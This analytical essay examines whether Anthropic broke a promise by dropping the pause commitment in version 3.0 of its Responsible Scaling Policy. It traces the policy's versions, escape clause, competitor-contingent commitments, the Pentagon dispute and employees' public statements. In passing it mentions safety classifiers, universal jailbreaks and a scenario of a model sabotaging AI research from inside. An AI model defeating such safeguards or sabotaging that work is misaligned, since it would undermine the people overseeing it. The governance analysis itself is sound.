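# Broken promises and trust in Anthropic after version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy

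## The Responsible Scaling Policy and the February 2026 change

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. The policy's best-known part was the pause commitment, a pledge to stop training a model or delay its release whenever the required safeguards were not in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Critics said Anthropic had broken a promise on which employees, researchers and others had based careers, strategy and support. Anthropic's staff replied that the company had always been free to revise the policy and that the old pledge had become harmful.

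Dario Amodei, now chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, now president, and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Duffy and Eadicicco, in CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, describe the founders as "OpenAI exiles worried about the dangers of AI". Anthropic has defended building a technology it warns about by arguing that powerful AI is coming even if one careful company abstains, and that a careful company at the front of the field can study the strongest models and influence its rivals to adopt better practices.

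Accepting that argument takes a lot of trust. A company that sells AI has commercial incentives to move fast, so anyone persuaded by Anthropic's case needs a reason to believe it will slow down when the danger requires it. For two and a half years, the RSP was the most concrete reason available.

### What the policy was for

Anthropic took the idea of a responsible scaling policy from METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states what level of AI ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up AI until those protections improve. METR thought wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. It also expected that voluntary commitments would not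 be enough, and meant them as a first step that concerned companies could take on their own.

Anthropic built its version from if-then commitments: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place first. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. The "then" is an AI Safety Level (ASL), a numbered set of safeguards in which higher numbers are stricter. Anthropic modeled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

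Biological weapons are the plainest example. Suppose a chatbot could give serious help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wanted to make and release a pathogen. Under the RSP, Anthropic could not deploy such a model until it had ASL-3 safeguards. The ordinary ASL-2 protections, which amounted to training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding against opportunistic theft, were not enough. To limit misuse under ASL-3, Anthropic runs classifiers, separate AI programs that screen what users type and what Claude writes back, and that block material of concern. ASL-3 also covers theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without any of Anthropic's restrictions, so ASL-3 calls for defenses strong enough to stop sophisticated attackers short of a state.

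Anthropic had to act on that commitment in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It announced that it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protection. But the rule also covered any model that the company could not show to be far enough below the threshold, and Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution. The company had begun preparing earlier. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the preceding model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require the stricter standard, but the company saw a growing risk that the next models would.

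The episode is good evidence that an if-then commitment could change what Anthropic did. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would have kept its commitment to pause. Anthropic had the safeguards ready in time, and at what it later called reasonable cost, so it did not have to choose between keeping that commitment and releasing its product.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it described what it had originally hoped the policy would achieve. Within the company, the RSP was meant to be a "forcing function" that got safeguards finished sooner by requiring them before a launch. Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", in which other developers would adopt similar policies and lawmakers would eventually draw on them. It planned to use the thresholds to persuade governments and competitors as well. If it found that a model could support making a bioweapon from start to finish,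 it would apply its own safeguards and show them the evidence. The company recognized that some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, might be impossible for any single developer, and it hoped that governments would be ready to help by then.

Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have done so since 2023 and describes these frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

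This history is relevant to the later accusation. A forcing function can work even if nobody is watching, but Anthropic could lead by example only if others took its example seriously. The plan therefore seems to have involved some reliance, which means making a decision because one expects another party to keep its word.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 is a complete rewrite. Anthropic removed the pause commitment and stopped setting ASLs for future models, though it kept the ASL-3 safeguards already in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include some unilateral commitments, which hold whatever other companies do. Most of the stricter measures are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix adds competitor-contingent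 commitments, which apply only under stated conditions about rival companies. For instance, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap is a published list of safety goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The Risk Reports are periodic public assessments of the risks from its models.

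The company's main reason was that a developer who paused alone would leave the field to less careful ones. This argument rests on marginal risk, the risk that one company's models add to what other companies' models already pose. The argument was already partly present in the old policy, which had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals pressed ahead without them. Anthropic had broadened that clause in the second version. Williams and Freund therefore describe part of the change as a switch of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards and could loosen them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from a lower level and will tighten its safeguards if competitors tighten theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

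Dario Amodei and Anthropic's board approved the new policy unanimously, according to a TIME report that Slashdot summarized in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Under the amendment procedure, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board then decides in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the body meant to hold the board to Anthropic's public-benefit purpose. The Trust cannot veto changes. Anthropic announced much the same procedure in 2023, so a careful reader of the first policy could have known that the board had the power to change it. It is harder to say how such a reader could reasonably have expected the board to use that power.

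The main dates, with those of the Pentagon dispute that ran alongside, are these:

- **19 September 2023:** Anthropic's first RSP takes effect.
- **May 2025:** Anthropic switches on ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4.
- **24 February 2026:** Version 3.0 takes effect. On the same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Amodei until Friday 27 February to accept unrestricted military use of Claude.
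- **26 February 2026:** Anthropic refuses.
- **27 February 2026:** President Trump posts that the government will cancel its contract with Anthropic, and Hegseth posts that he will designate the company a supply chain risk.
- **3 to 5 March 2026:** Hegseth makes the formal determination, Anthropic receives notice of it, and the Pentagon announces it. Anthropic challenges it in court.
- **1 April 2026:** Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, publishes "A Matter of Trust", his essay on version 3.0.

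Anthropic made three smaller updates to the policy between April and the end of May (Anthropic, 2026), and version 3.4 followed on 8 July.

### The Pentagon dispute

Hegseth's ultimatum concerned a different set of rules, the terms in Anthropic's contracts. Anthropic had loosened these for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, according to the court opinion that Bot Mutiny summarizes in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. That language was incompatible with Anthropic's restrictions.

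Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two penalties at the meeting on 24 February. The Pentagon could cut ties and declare the company a supply chain risk, which would keep Claude out of defense work. Or it could invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defense, and force Anthropic to tailor its model to the military's needs. A contract worth $200 million was at stake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic was the last of its peers not to supply a new internal military network.

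Hegseth chose the supply chain designation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, no other AI company, including Chinese ones, had faced an equivalent sanction. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a federal judge in California found over the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI use. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

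None of this falls under the RSP, which deals with catastrophic risks. Anthropic leaves other concerns to documents such as its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude. The pause commitment limited when Anthropic could build and release a model, while the terms Hegseth wanted removed limited what a customer could do with a model after release.

Still, the two events fell on the same day, and it is fair to ask whether one influenced the other. A source familiar with the matter told CNN that the policy change was "separate and unrelated". Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal the same thing, according to Gizmodo, whose writer found it hard not to connect the change with the Pentagon's pressure. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, attributed the shift to confidence in the product, not to military pressure, in a CNN interview carried in SouthGATV's *Anthropic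 ditches its core safety promise*. I would not rely on any of these statements.

 The first source is anonymous, the company has an interest in the answer, and Horowitz was judging from outside.

Version 3.0 runs to nineteen pages, arrived with a first Risk Report, and needed the board's approval, so Anthropic can hardly have produced it in response to a meeting held the same day. Slower pressure is still possible. Hegseth's directive dates from January, and Gizmodo cites a Semafor report that the Pentagon was already asking Anthropic in December about using Claude to launch missiles against incoming missiles. But nothing in version 3.0 met the Pentagon's demand, and Anthropic turned that demand down two days later. Anthropic named an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for the change, so Washington politics did contribute to it, but there is no good public evidence that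 the contract dispute did.

The coincidence complicated Anthropic's reputation. Within three days, the company dropped its pause commitment and, at considerable risk to its business, refused to give up two limits on the Pentagon's use of its AI. AI researchers applauded the refusal on social media. More surprisingly, so did Jack Shanahan, who had led Project Maven, the Pentagon drone-footage program that Google employees protested in 2018. In OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026), he calls the company's red lines "reasonable". The refusal is some evidence of how Anthropic behaves under pressure, but it has no bearing on whether the company was entitled to drop the pause commitment.

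### The question of a broken promise

Outside observers disagreed about version 3.0. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said it removed a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI, and described it as part of a trend in which companies weaken their safety commitments as the profits at stake grow. Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first but came to see it more positively, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow in practice. But they also write that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way.

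Much therefore depends on what Anthropic had promised. A company that publishes a policy and reserves the right to amend it has not obviously promised to keep it forever. But if its employees made the pledge sound firmer than the text did, and people took jobs or gave their support because of that, the amendment procedure is a weak defense. Good reasons might still excuse a broken promise, but they would not by themselves show how far to believe the next one. Did Anthropic break a promise in February 2026, and what does the answer mean for trust in the commitments it makes now?

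## What the written policy promised, version by version

Anthropic put the pause commitment on the second page of its first policy, version 1.0. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale outpaced its ability to carry out the safety procedures for the corresponding AI Safety Level. It used "scaling" to mean making its systems more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms.

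In 2023, Anthropic warned that some of the required safeguards might depend on research breakthroughs. It had therefore already considered that a safeguard might be out of reach, and it planned to stop until that changed.

Anthropic also set out how a pause would work. It would test a model each time its effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more hardware, grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give warning before a model was dangerous. If a model triggered the warning and the next level's safeguards were missing, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the tests turned out to be oversensitive, it could write new ones and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place, which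 at ASL-3 were mainly protections against theft. If the model had already reached that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The policy was stronger than a statement of good intentions. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" its protocols and called the pause commitment perhaps their most notable aspect.

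In version 1.0, Anthropic measured a model's risk against a baseline of tools such as search engines and textbooks. It could move a model down a level if society's defenses improved or if dangerous information became easier to find. But in a footnote, it excluded other companies' language models from the calculation to avoid a "race to the bottom". The fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The footnote concerns only how Anthropic sorts models into levels, but in it Anthropic rejected the marginal-risk argument on which version 3.0 depends, that a danger counts for less when a competitor is already causing it.

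Anthropic reserved the right to change the policy. It expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting the tests. It could also imagine a "substantial loosening" in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless the state was stopped, and AI would help with the defense. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

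Anthropic never strictly promised to loosen the policy only in an emergency. It stated an expectation and gave an emergency as an example. Still, an ordinary reader would have taken an emergency to be a requirement for loosening the rules, since Anthropic had little reason to describe such a demanding case if the board could loosen them substantially whenever it thought best.

### The escape clause

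In the same month, METR suggested that companies write a different exception into their policies. It worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones moved as fast as they could. Under its proposal, a developer could keep scaling if it believed that the risks from other companies' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would keep working with governments on limits for all developers, including itself. It would also have to tell its employees, board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

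Anthropic adopted something closer to this in version 2.0, in October 2024. It dropped the "extreme emergency" language and, as Williams and Freund point out, broadened the exception to its commitments. It also stated the main pledge more simply, describing the RSP as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic kept this wording until version 3.0.

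The pledge opens the executive summary of version 2.2, the last version before the rewrite. The escape clause is in a footnote on page 13, attached to the sentence about how the board amends the policy. Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because the "incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

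The condition about small incremental risk is weaker than it looks. Anthropic assumed that its own contribution to the risk would be small once a careless rival was close enough, and did not promise to demonstrate this. The assumption could easily be wrong, for example if Anthropic's model was much more capable than the rival's or much easier to steal.

METR's clause was stricter in two respects. It required a company to try lobbying before it went ahead, whereas Anthropic promised to lobby if it lowered its safeguards. It also required the company to state that its own scaling was no longer safe, which is harder to announce than a general level of risk that everyone contributes to. But an ordinary commercial competitor could trigger either clause, which makes both much easier to invoke than the emergency in version 1.0.

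Williams and Freund conclude that the escape clause made all of Anthropic's commitments "conditional in principle". That seems right for the period from October 2024, and it is a reason not to describe the last version of the pause commitment as absolute. But Anthropic had still made the exit depend on an outside event and a public admission.

### The revisions before 2026

Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before version 3.0, sometimes in ways it had told readers to expect. After the first year, it reported several small failures to follow the letter of the policy, including a round of tests finished three days late, and concluded that it needed more flexibility. In version 2.0, it extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below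 each threshold. Anthropic had previously required ASL-3 for a model with an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help, but it now treated that ability as a checkpoint that called for more testing.

Two changes in the spring of 2025 were more contentious. The first concerned Anthropic's commitment in version 1.0 to define ASL-4, the next safety level, by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always know the next threshold. Before training its first ASL-3 model, Anthropic would describe the abilities that called for ASL-4 and develop tests to detect them early.

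Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, saying in the changelog that it added "unnecessary complexity" because dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on Anthropic's website describes the updates as minor and mentions the new promise, but not the one it replaced.

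Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete, an online publication that covers AI, noticed the missing definition. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered the warning tests, which the current policy did not describe in any detail. It also corrected its article to note that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from Anthropic's website, discussed the change.

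Anthropic was right about the thresholds. Version 2.2 has one for weapons and one for AI research that call for ASL-4 protections, and the company announced that it had ruled out the need for the ASL-4 standard in Opus 4. But it had not written that standard, and for the weapons threshold it only planned to "add more information about what those entail" in a later update. It is unclear whether the 2023 promise required Anthropic to write the standard. The detailed commitment covered abilities and tests, not safeguards. But Anthropic explained in the same document that "ASL-N" primarily meant a set of safety measures, and on that reading it could not define ASL-4 without writing them.

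Obsolete also asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. The spokesperson rejected the idea that the policy "can be updated at any time", saying that Anthropic had a defined process and that the board had to approve changes. The spokesperson did not identify any change that the board could not make.

The second change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its model weights, including attempts by its own employees. The standard had made one explicit exception for insiders, which covered "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic widened the exception to all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

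"Sophisticated" is a misleading word here because Anthropic defined it by access, not skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. ASL-3 no longer required protection against these employees, who are the best placed to steal a model. The policy gives no estimate of how many there are.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision and explained it in the changelog. In the bioweapons scenario, it said, the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's restrictions, than through theft, which few employees could carry out anyway. In the AI research scenario, the main danger was a model sabotaging Anthropic's work from the inside, which it could do without being stolen.

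The first reason is plausible. The second is harder to accept, because ASL-3 security had to be enough for every model up to the next AI research threshold, and a model just short of that threshold would be well worth stealing. Anthropic also lowered the standard a week before it first applied, so people will suspect that it could not meet the old one. The timing doesn't prove this, but outsiders had no good way to check.

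### Company plans and industry recommendations

In earlier revisions, Anthropic changed particular safeguards and definitions. In version 3.0, it changed the consequences of not having a required safeguard in place. Anthropic now sets out its policy in a table that lists each dangerous ability, what Anthropic plans to do about it, and what the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's own plans can be much less demanding than its recommendations for the industry. For a model that could help a well-funded team of experts create a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that such a team will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by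 stealing it. Anthropic thinks this would probably mean security at about the fourth level of a scale from the research organization RAND, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states.

Much of the old standard remains as advice. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it believed its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning, and that it would advocate for the whole industry to adopt them. It still advocates for strict safeguards, but it no longer promises to stop if it lacks them.

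Appendix A of version 3.0 contains the exceptions, which are commitments that depend on what competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI. For now, Anthropic's test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

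| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do | Is delay required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
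| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first two scenarios leave a large gap between them. If even one competitor is close behind and cannot make a strong safety argument, neither scenario applies and Anthropic has no duty to delay. Anthropic may also proceed when the evidence is unclear, because both duties depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

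Anthropic added a check on its use of the marginal-risk argument. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too, which gives the Trust a veto it does not have over changes to the policy itself. When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must also compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

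### One case under three versions

To compare the versions, suppose Anthropic has trained a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Its weights are secure against theft by ordinary criminals but not by a determined state. A rival with no comparable safeguards will have a similar model in three months.

In **version 1.0**, Anthropic set no threshold in these terms. But it guessed that a model would belong in ASL-4 if its weights would give "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program", and that ASL-4 security would have to make theft "prohibitively costly for state-level actors". If it had later adopted those guesses, the model would fail the standard. Anthropic would have to lock down the weights, consider deleting them, and hold off on further training and deployment until it had the right security. The rival would not change this, because a careless company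 is not a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic had refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. But Anthropic would write the ASL-4 standard itself, and nothing in version 1.0 required the final standard to be as strict as the guess.

**Version 2.2** states the threshold explicitly and shows how Anthropic calculated it. Anthropic estimated that computing power for the leading models had grown about 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training contributed a factor of 3. Together, these multiply to about 35-fold growth in effective compute per year. Two years of progress in one would be 35 times 35, which Anthropic rounds to a thousandfold increase. A model that could cause this needed at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described as protection against theft by states. The model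 in the example lacks this security, so Anthropic may not train or deploy it.

But Anthropic might now be able to use the escape clause. A rival three months away is arguably about to pass the threshold, and it has no equivalent safeguards. The board could lower the requirement if Anthropic publicly acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. It is doubtful that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small, because for three months it would have the only such model in the world, and a state could steal it. On a strict reading, the clause would not yet apply, but a lenient reader would point out that Anthropic left that judgment to itself.

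Under version 3.0, the model is highly capable by definition, but Appendix A would not require Anthropic to delay it. Anthropic does not have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, because one will have it in three months. That competitor has no safeguards, so not every competitor can make a strong safety argument, and the rival has no better safeguard for Anthropic to copy. Anthropic would still have to keep its ASL-3 protections, carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyze detailed logs of its AI development, and publish an account of the risks. If it relied heavily on the rival's existence to justify going ahead, it would need the approval of the board and the Trust. Protection against theft by states would remain a recommendation.

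In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Anthropic made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. But it never needed a policy to do that, and the older versions were valuable because they created an obligation to pause.

Whether Anthropic must delay depends heavily on its nearest competitor. If that competitor were three years behind, Anthropic would have to delay under all three versions. If it were three months behind but had excellent safeguards, version 3.0 would still require Anthropic to wait until it had matched them. Anthropic gave up the duty to stop when a less careful company is close behind, which is when stopping would hurt it most and is also the situation that people worried about an AI race have most reason to expect.

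### How far the right to revise goes

Anthropic had the authority to make this change. No version of the policy exempted any part of it from amendment, and Anthropic had told readers from the start that the document would evolve. Even the "extreme emergency" language was gone by February 2026, because the company had removed it sixteen months earlier. The texts do not support an accusation that Anthropic broke its own amendment rules.

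The right to revise the policy was clearly meant for changes such as new thresholds, better tests and different safeguards, which keep the basic rule that Anthropic stops when its safeguards fall short. It is less clear whether it was also meant for removing the pause commitment, which eliminates that rule. The emergency in version 1.0 and the escape clause were the only situations Anthropic described in which it might substantially relax its requirements.

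In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the general obligation in advance. It wrote that it was preparing for a world in which one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, and that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic did not present the change as a use of the escape clause, which allowed it to lower a particular safeguard in response to a particular rival.

Anthropic's own description of the old policy also makes the change look larger. In the introduction to version 3.0, the company wrote that the previous RSP had committed it to making its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is hard to reconcile with the defense that the commitment had always depended on competitors. The old policy's escape clause shows that the description is not quite accurate, but it is still Anthropic's account of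 what it had promised.

Stretching the right to revise this far would also defeat the purpose of a commitment to pause. A company needs such a commitment only when pausing would hurt its business. If that harm is itself a good enough reason to amend the policy, the commitment has no force in the situations it was written for. It guarantees only that the board will vote and publish the new text before the company carries on. Version 3.0 slightly weakened even the notice requirement. Anthropic used to promise to publish changes before they took effect, and it may now publish them on the same day.

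The amendment procedure therefore shows that Anthropic was allowed to withdraw the promise, but not that it never made one. The strength of a person's complaint depends partly on which version they relied on. Readers of version 1.0 had good grounds to think that only an emergency would release Anthropic from its duty to pause. By version 2.2, they could have found the escape clause and should have known that a reckless competitor might be enough. However, the clause was in footnote 17, and few people read that far into a policy. Many of those who relied on the policy had also heard Anthropic's employees describe it.

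## What Anthropic employees told outsiders

Anthropic's employees talked about the RSP on internet forums, at conferences and in private, and some of them made it sound firmer than its text was. Written exchanges are the best evidence of this because they don't depend on anyone's memory. The one that critics cite most took place on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, in October 2023, about a month after Anthropic published version 1.0.

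### "Very clear" conditions

A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause", for how long, or which safeguards would allow it to continue. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the critic was hard to take seriously and had clearly not read the policy. He wrote that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause commitment, and went through the ASL-3 requirements for security and testing. He said he was disappointed in such "exceedingly lazy takes", though he considered the safeguards themselves insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe.

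Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, sided with the critic. He argued that the ASL-3 security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it chose to spend the money, so he couldn't see how they would ever stop the company from scaling when it wanted to. Hubinger conceded that this was a "relatively weak commitment in terms of a scaling pause". But he said Anthropic had promised to meet the requirements before it had an ASL-3 model, so it might have to stop and catch up, and it had also promised to write further conditions for ASL-4. In his view, Anthropic had "already committed to a scaling pause under certain circumstances".

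Neither of them discussed whether Anthropic might remove the commitment. Habryka objected at the time that the conditions were too easy to meet.

Habryka brought up the exchange with Hubinger again in February 2026, in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky's essay on why he wanted version 3.0. Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, helped METR develop the idea of such policies and is married to Anthropic's president. Habryka wrote that exchanges like this one had been routine. He said Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but its defenders "frequently dismissed and insulted" people who predicted that it would use that right.

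Hubinger replied that Habryka had misused the quotation. He said he had been answering a claim that the text did not state the conditions for a pause, which it did, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a different question. He added that people should now put less faith in RSPs as a strategy. He said he had always been clear that the strategy depended on governments turning such policies into regulation, citing his 2023 post *RSPs are pauses done right*, and that he now considered such regulation extremely unlikely.

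Habryka didn't accept this, because the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and that turned out to depend mostly on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. He compared Hubinger to a website operator who scolds a user for doubting that private messages are safe, points to the privacy policy, and a week later invokes a clause that lets him change the policy and give the messages to strangers. The operator could say he had only been describing the policy, but the user would still have reason to be angry.

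Hubinger's defense fits most of what he wrote in 2023. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who is otherwise critical of how his colleagues talked about the RSP, also thinks the quotation is a bad example. The first paragraph of version 1.0, the version Hubinger was defending, both calls the policy a "public commitment" and says it "will evolve over time".

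But the defense doesn't cover Hubinger's statement near the end of the thread that there was "a reasonable chance" the security commitments would lead Anthropic to pause. There he was forecasting what the company would do, not describing a document. A forecast is weaker than a promise, and Hubinger was speaking for himself. Still, a reader could reasonably conclude that someone inside Anthropic expected it to follow the rule even if that meant stopping.

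### The prediction market

Hubinger suggested a prediction market on the question, and Habryka opened one on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. He called it *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments cause them to pause scaling for at least one month?* It covered only the security commitments as they stood on 28 October 2023. He and Hubinger would decide the outcome together, and if they disagreed, Habryka would ask five other people in turn, including Karnofsky. Hubinger asked Habryka to change the terms so that the market would not resolve to "no" until Anthropic had reached ASL-4.

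One trader asked how the market would resolve if Anthropic replaced the commitments with others. Habryka answered that he would resolve it to "no" unless the new commitments were stronger in roughly every respect, since otherwise the old ones "did indeed not really matter".

Traders on the market put the chance of a pause at 21% at one point and 11% at another. Mowshowitz reports that it was close to zero by April 2026. Anthropic could have kept every commitment without ever pausing, provided it always finished its safeguards in time, so these odds don't measure how badly it broke its word. It did finish the ASL-3 safeguards in time in May 2025, much as Habryka had predicted. The market mainly shows that Hubinger's forecast was wrong, and that at least one outsider had considered what would happen if Anthropic abandoned the commitments.

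### Habryka's account of private conversations

Habryka also says, from memory, that Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound them to a mast. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the ship's mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens when he heard them sing. People use it for someone who gives up a future choice because they expect to choose badly.

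He had sought many of these conversations because he thought Anthropic had already gone back on an earlier assurance about not advancing AI capabilities. He says that in almost all of them, employees contrasted that vague assurance with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to.

Employees also told him that Anthropic aimed to protect its models from state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. Habryka thought this goal was unachievable and predicted that Anthropic would change the ASL-4 security standard before it had to meet it. He says almost every employee he spoke to dismissed the prediction. Many told him to defer to Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, and said Clinton believed the company was on track. Habryka does not claim to have heard this from Clinton.

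The strongest qualification Habryka remembers is that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what worked. He says nobody told him that the commitments applied only if other companies adopted similar ones.

All of this comes from Habryka alone, and he does not name the employees or date the conversations. People can easily remember an assurance as firmer than it was after it is broken. He is also not neutral, because he thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and describes his dealings with it on this subject as almost universally terrible. In his favor, he argued publicly in 2023 that the policy would not force a pause, so he had doubts before the policy changed. He says that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, can confirm his complaints about the security goal. He also makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements on the RSP he calls clear and consistent over the years.

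Karnofsky confirms that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed programs at the next capability thresholds. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in the time available, except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He says he already thought the goal unachievable on very short timelines when he first promoted RSPs, but he expected that people would eventually "figure something out" if the problem became urgent.

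If Habryka's account is right, employees were confident about a goal that Karnofsky, one of the people behind the approach, privately doubted. This doesn't show that the employees shared his doubts, and he did not work at Anthropic when it wrote version 1.0.

### What insiders have conceded

Thomas provides the best corroboration because he supports version 3.0 and had little to gain from criticizing how Anthropic had presented the old policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, asked Thomas when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favorable environment, and whether it had told its staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh also accused Anthropic and its employees of using the firmer version of the commitments to dismiss critics and recruit people worried about safety.

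Thomas answered that much of the text of version 1.0, many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, and the general impression Anthropic gave had "presented a much more ironclad view" than version 3.0 does. He said this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", and he included himself among the employees who had acted poorly. He expected that employees had used the commitments to dismiss critics, though he thought the Hubinger exchange was a bad example. He also agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment.

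He also recalled that he had been fairly open for some time about his view that a unilateral pause was unlikely. Anthropic's staff evidently did not all tell outsiders the same thing.

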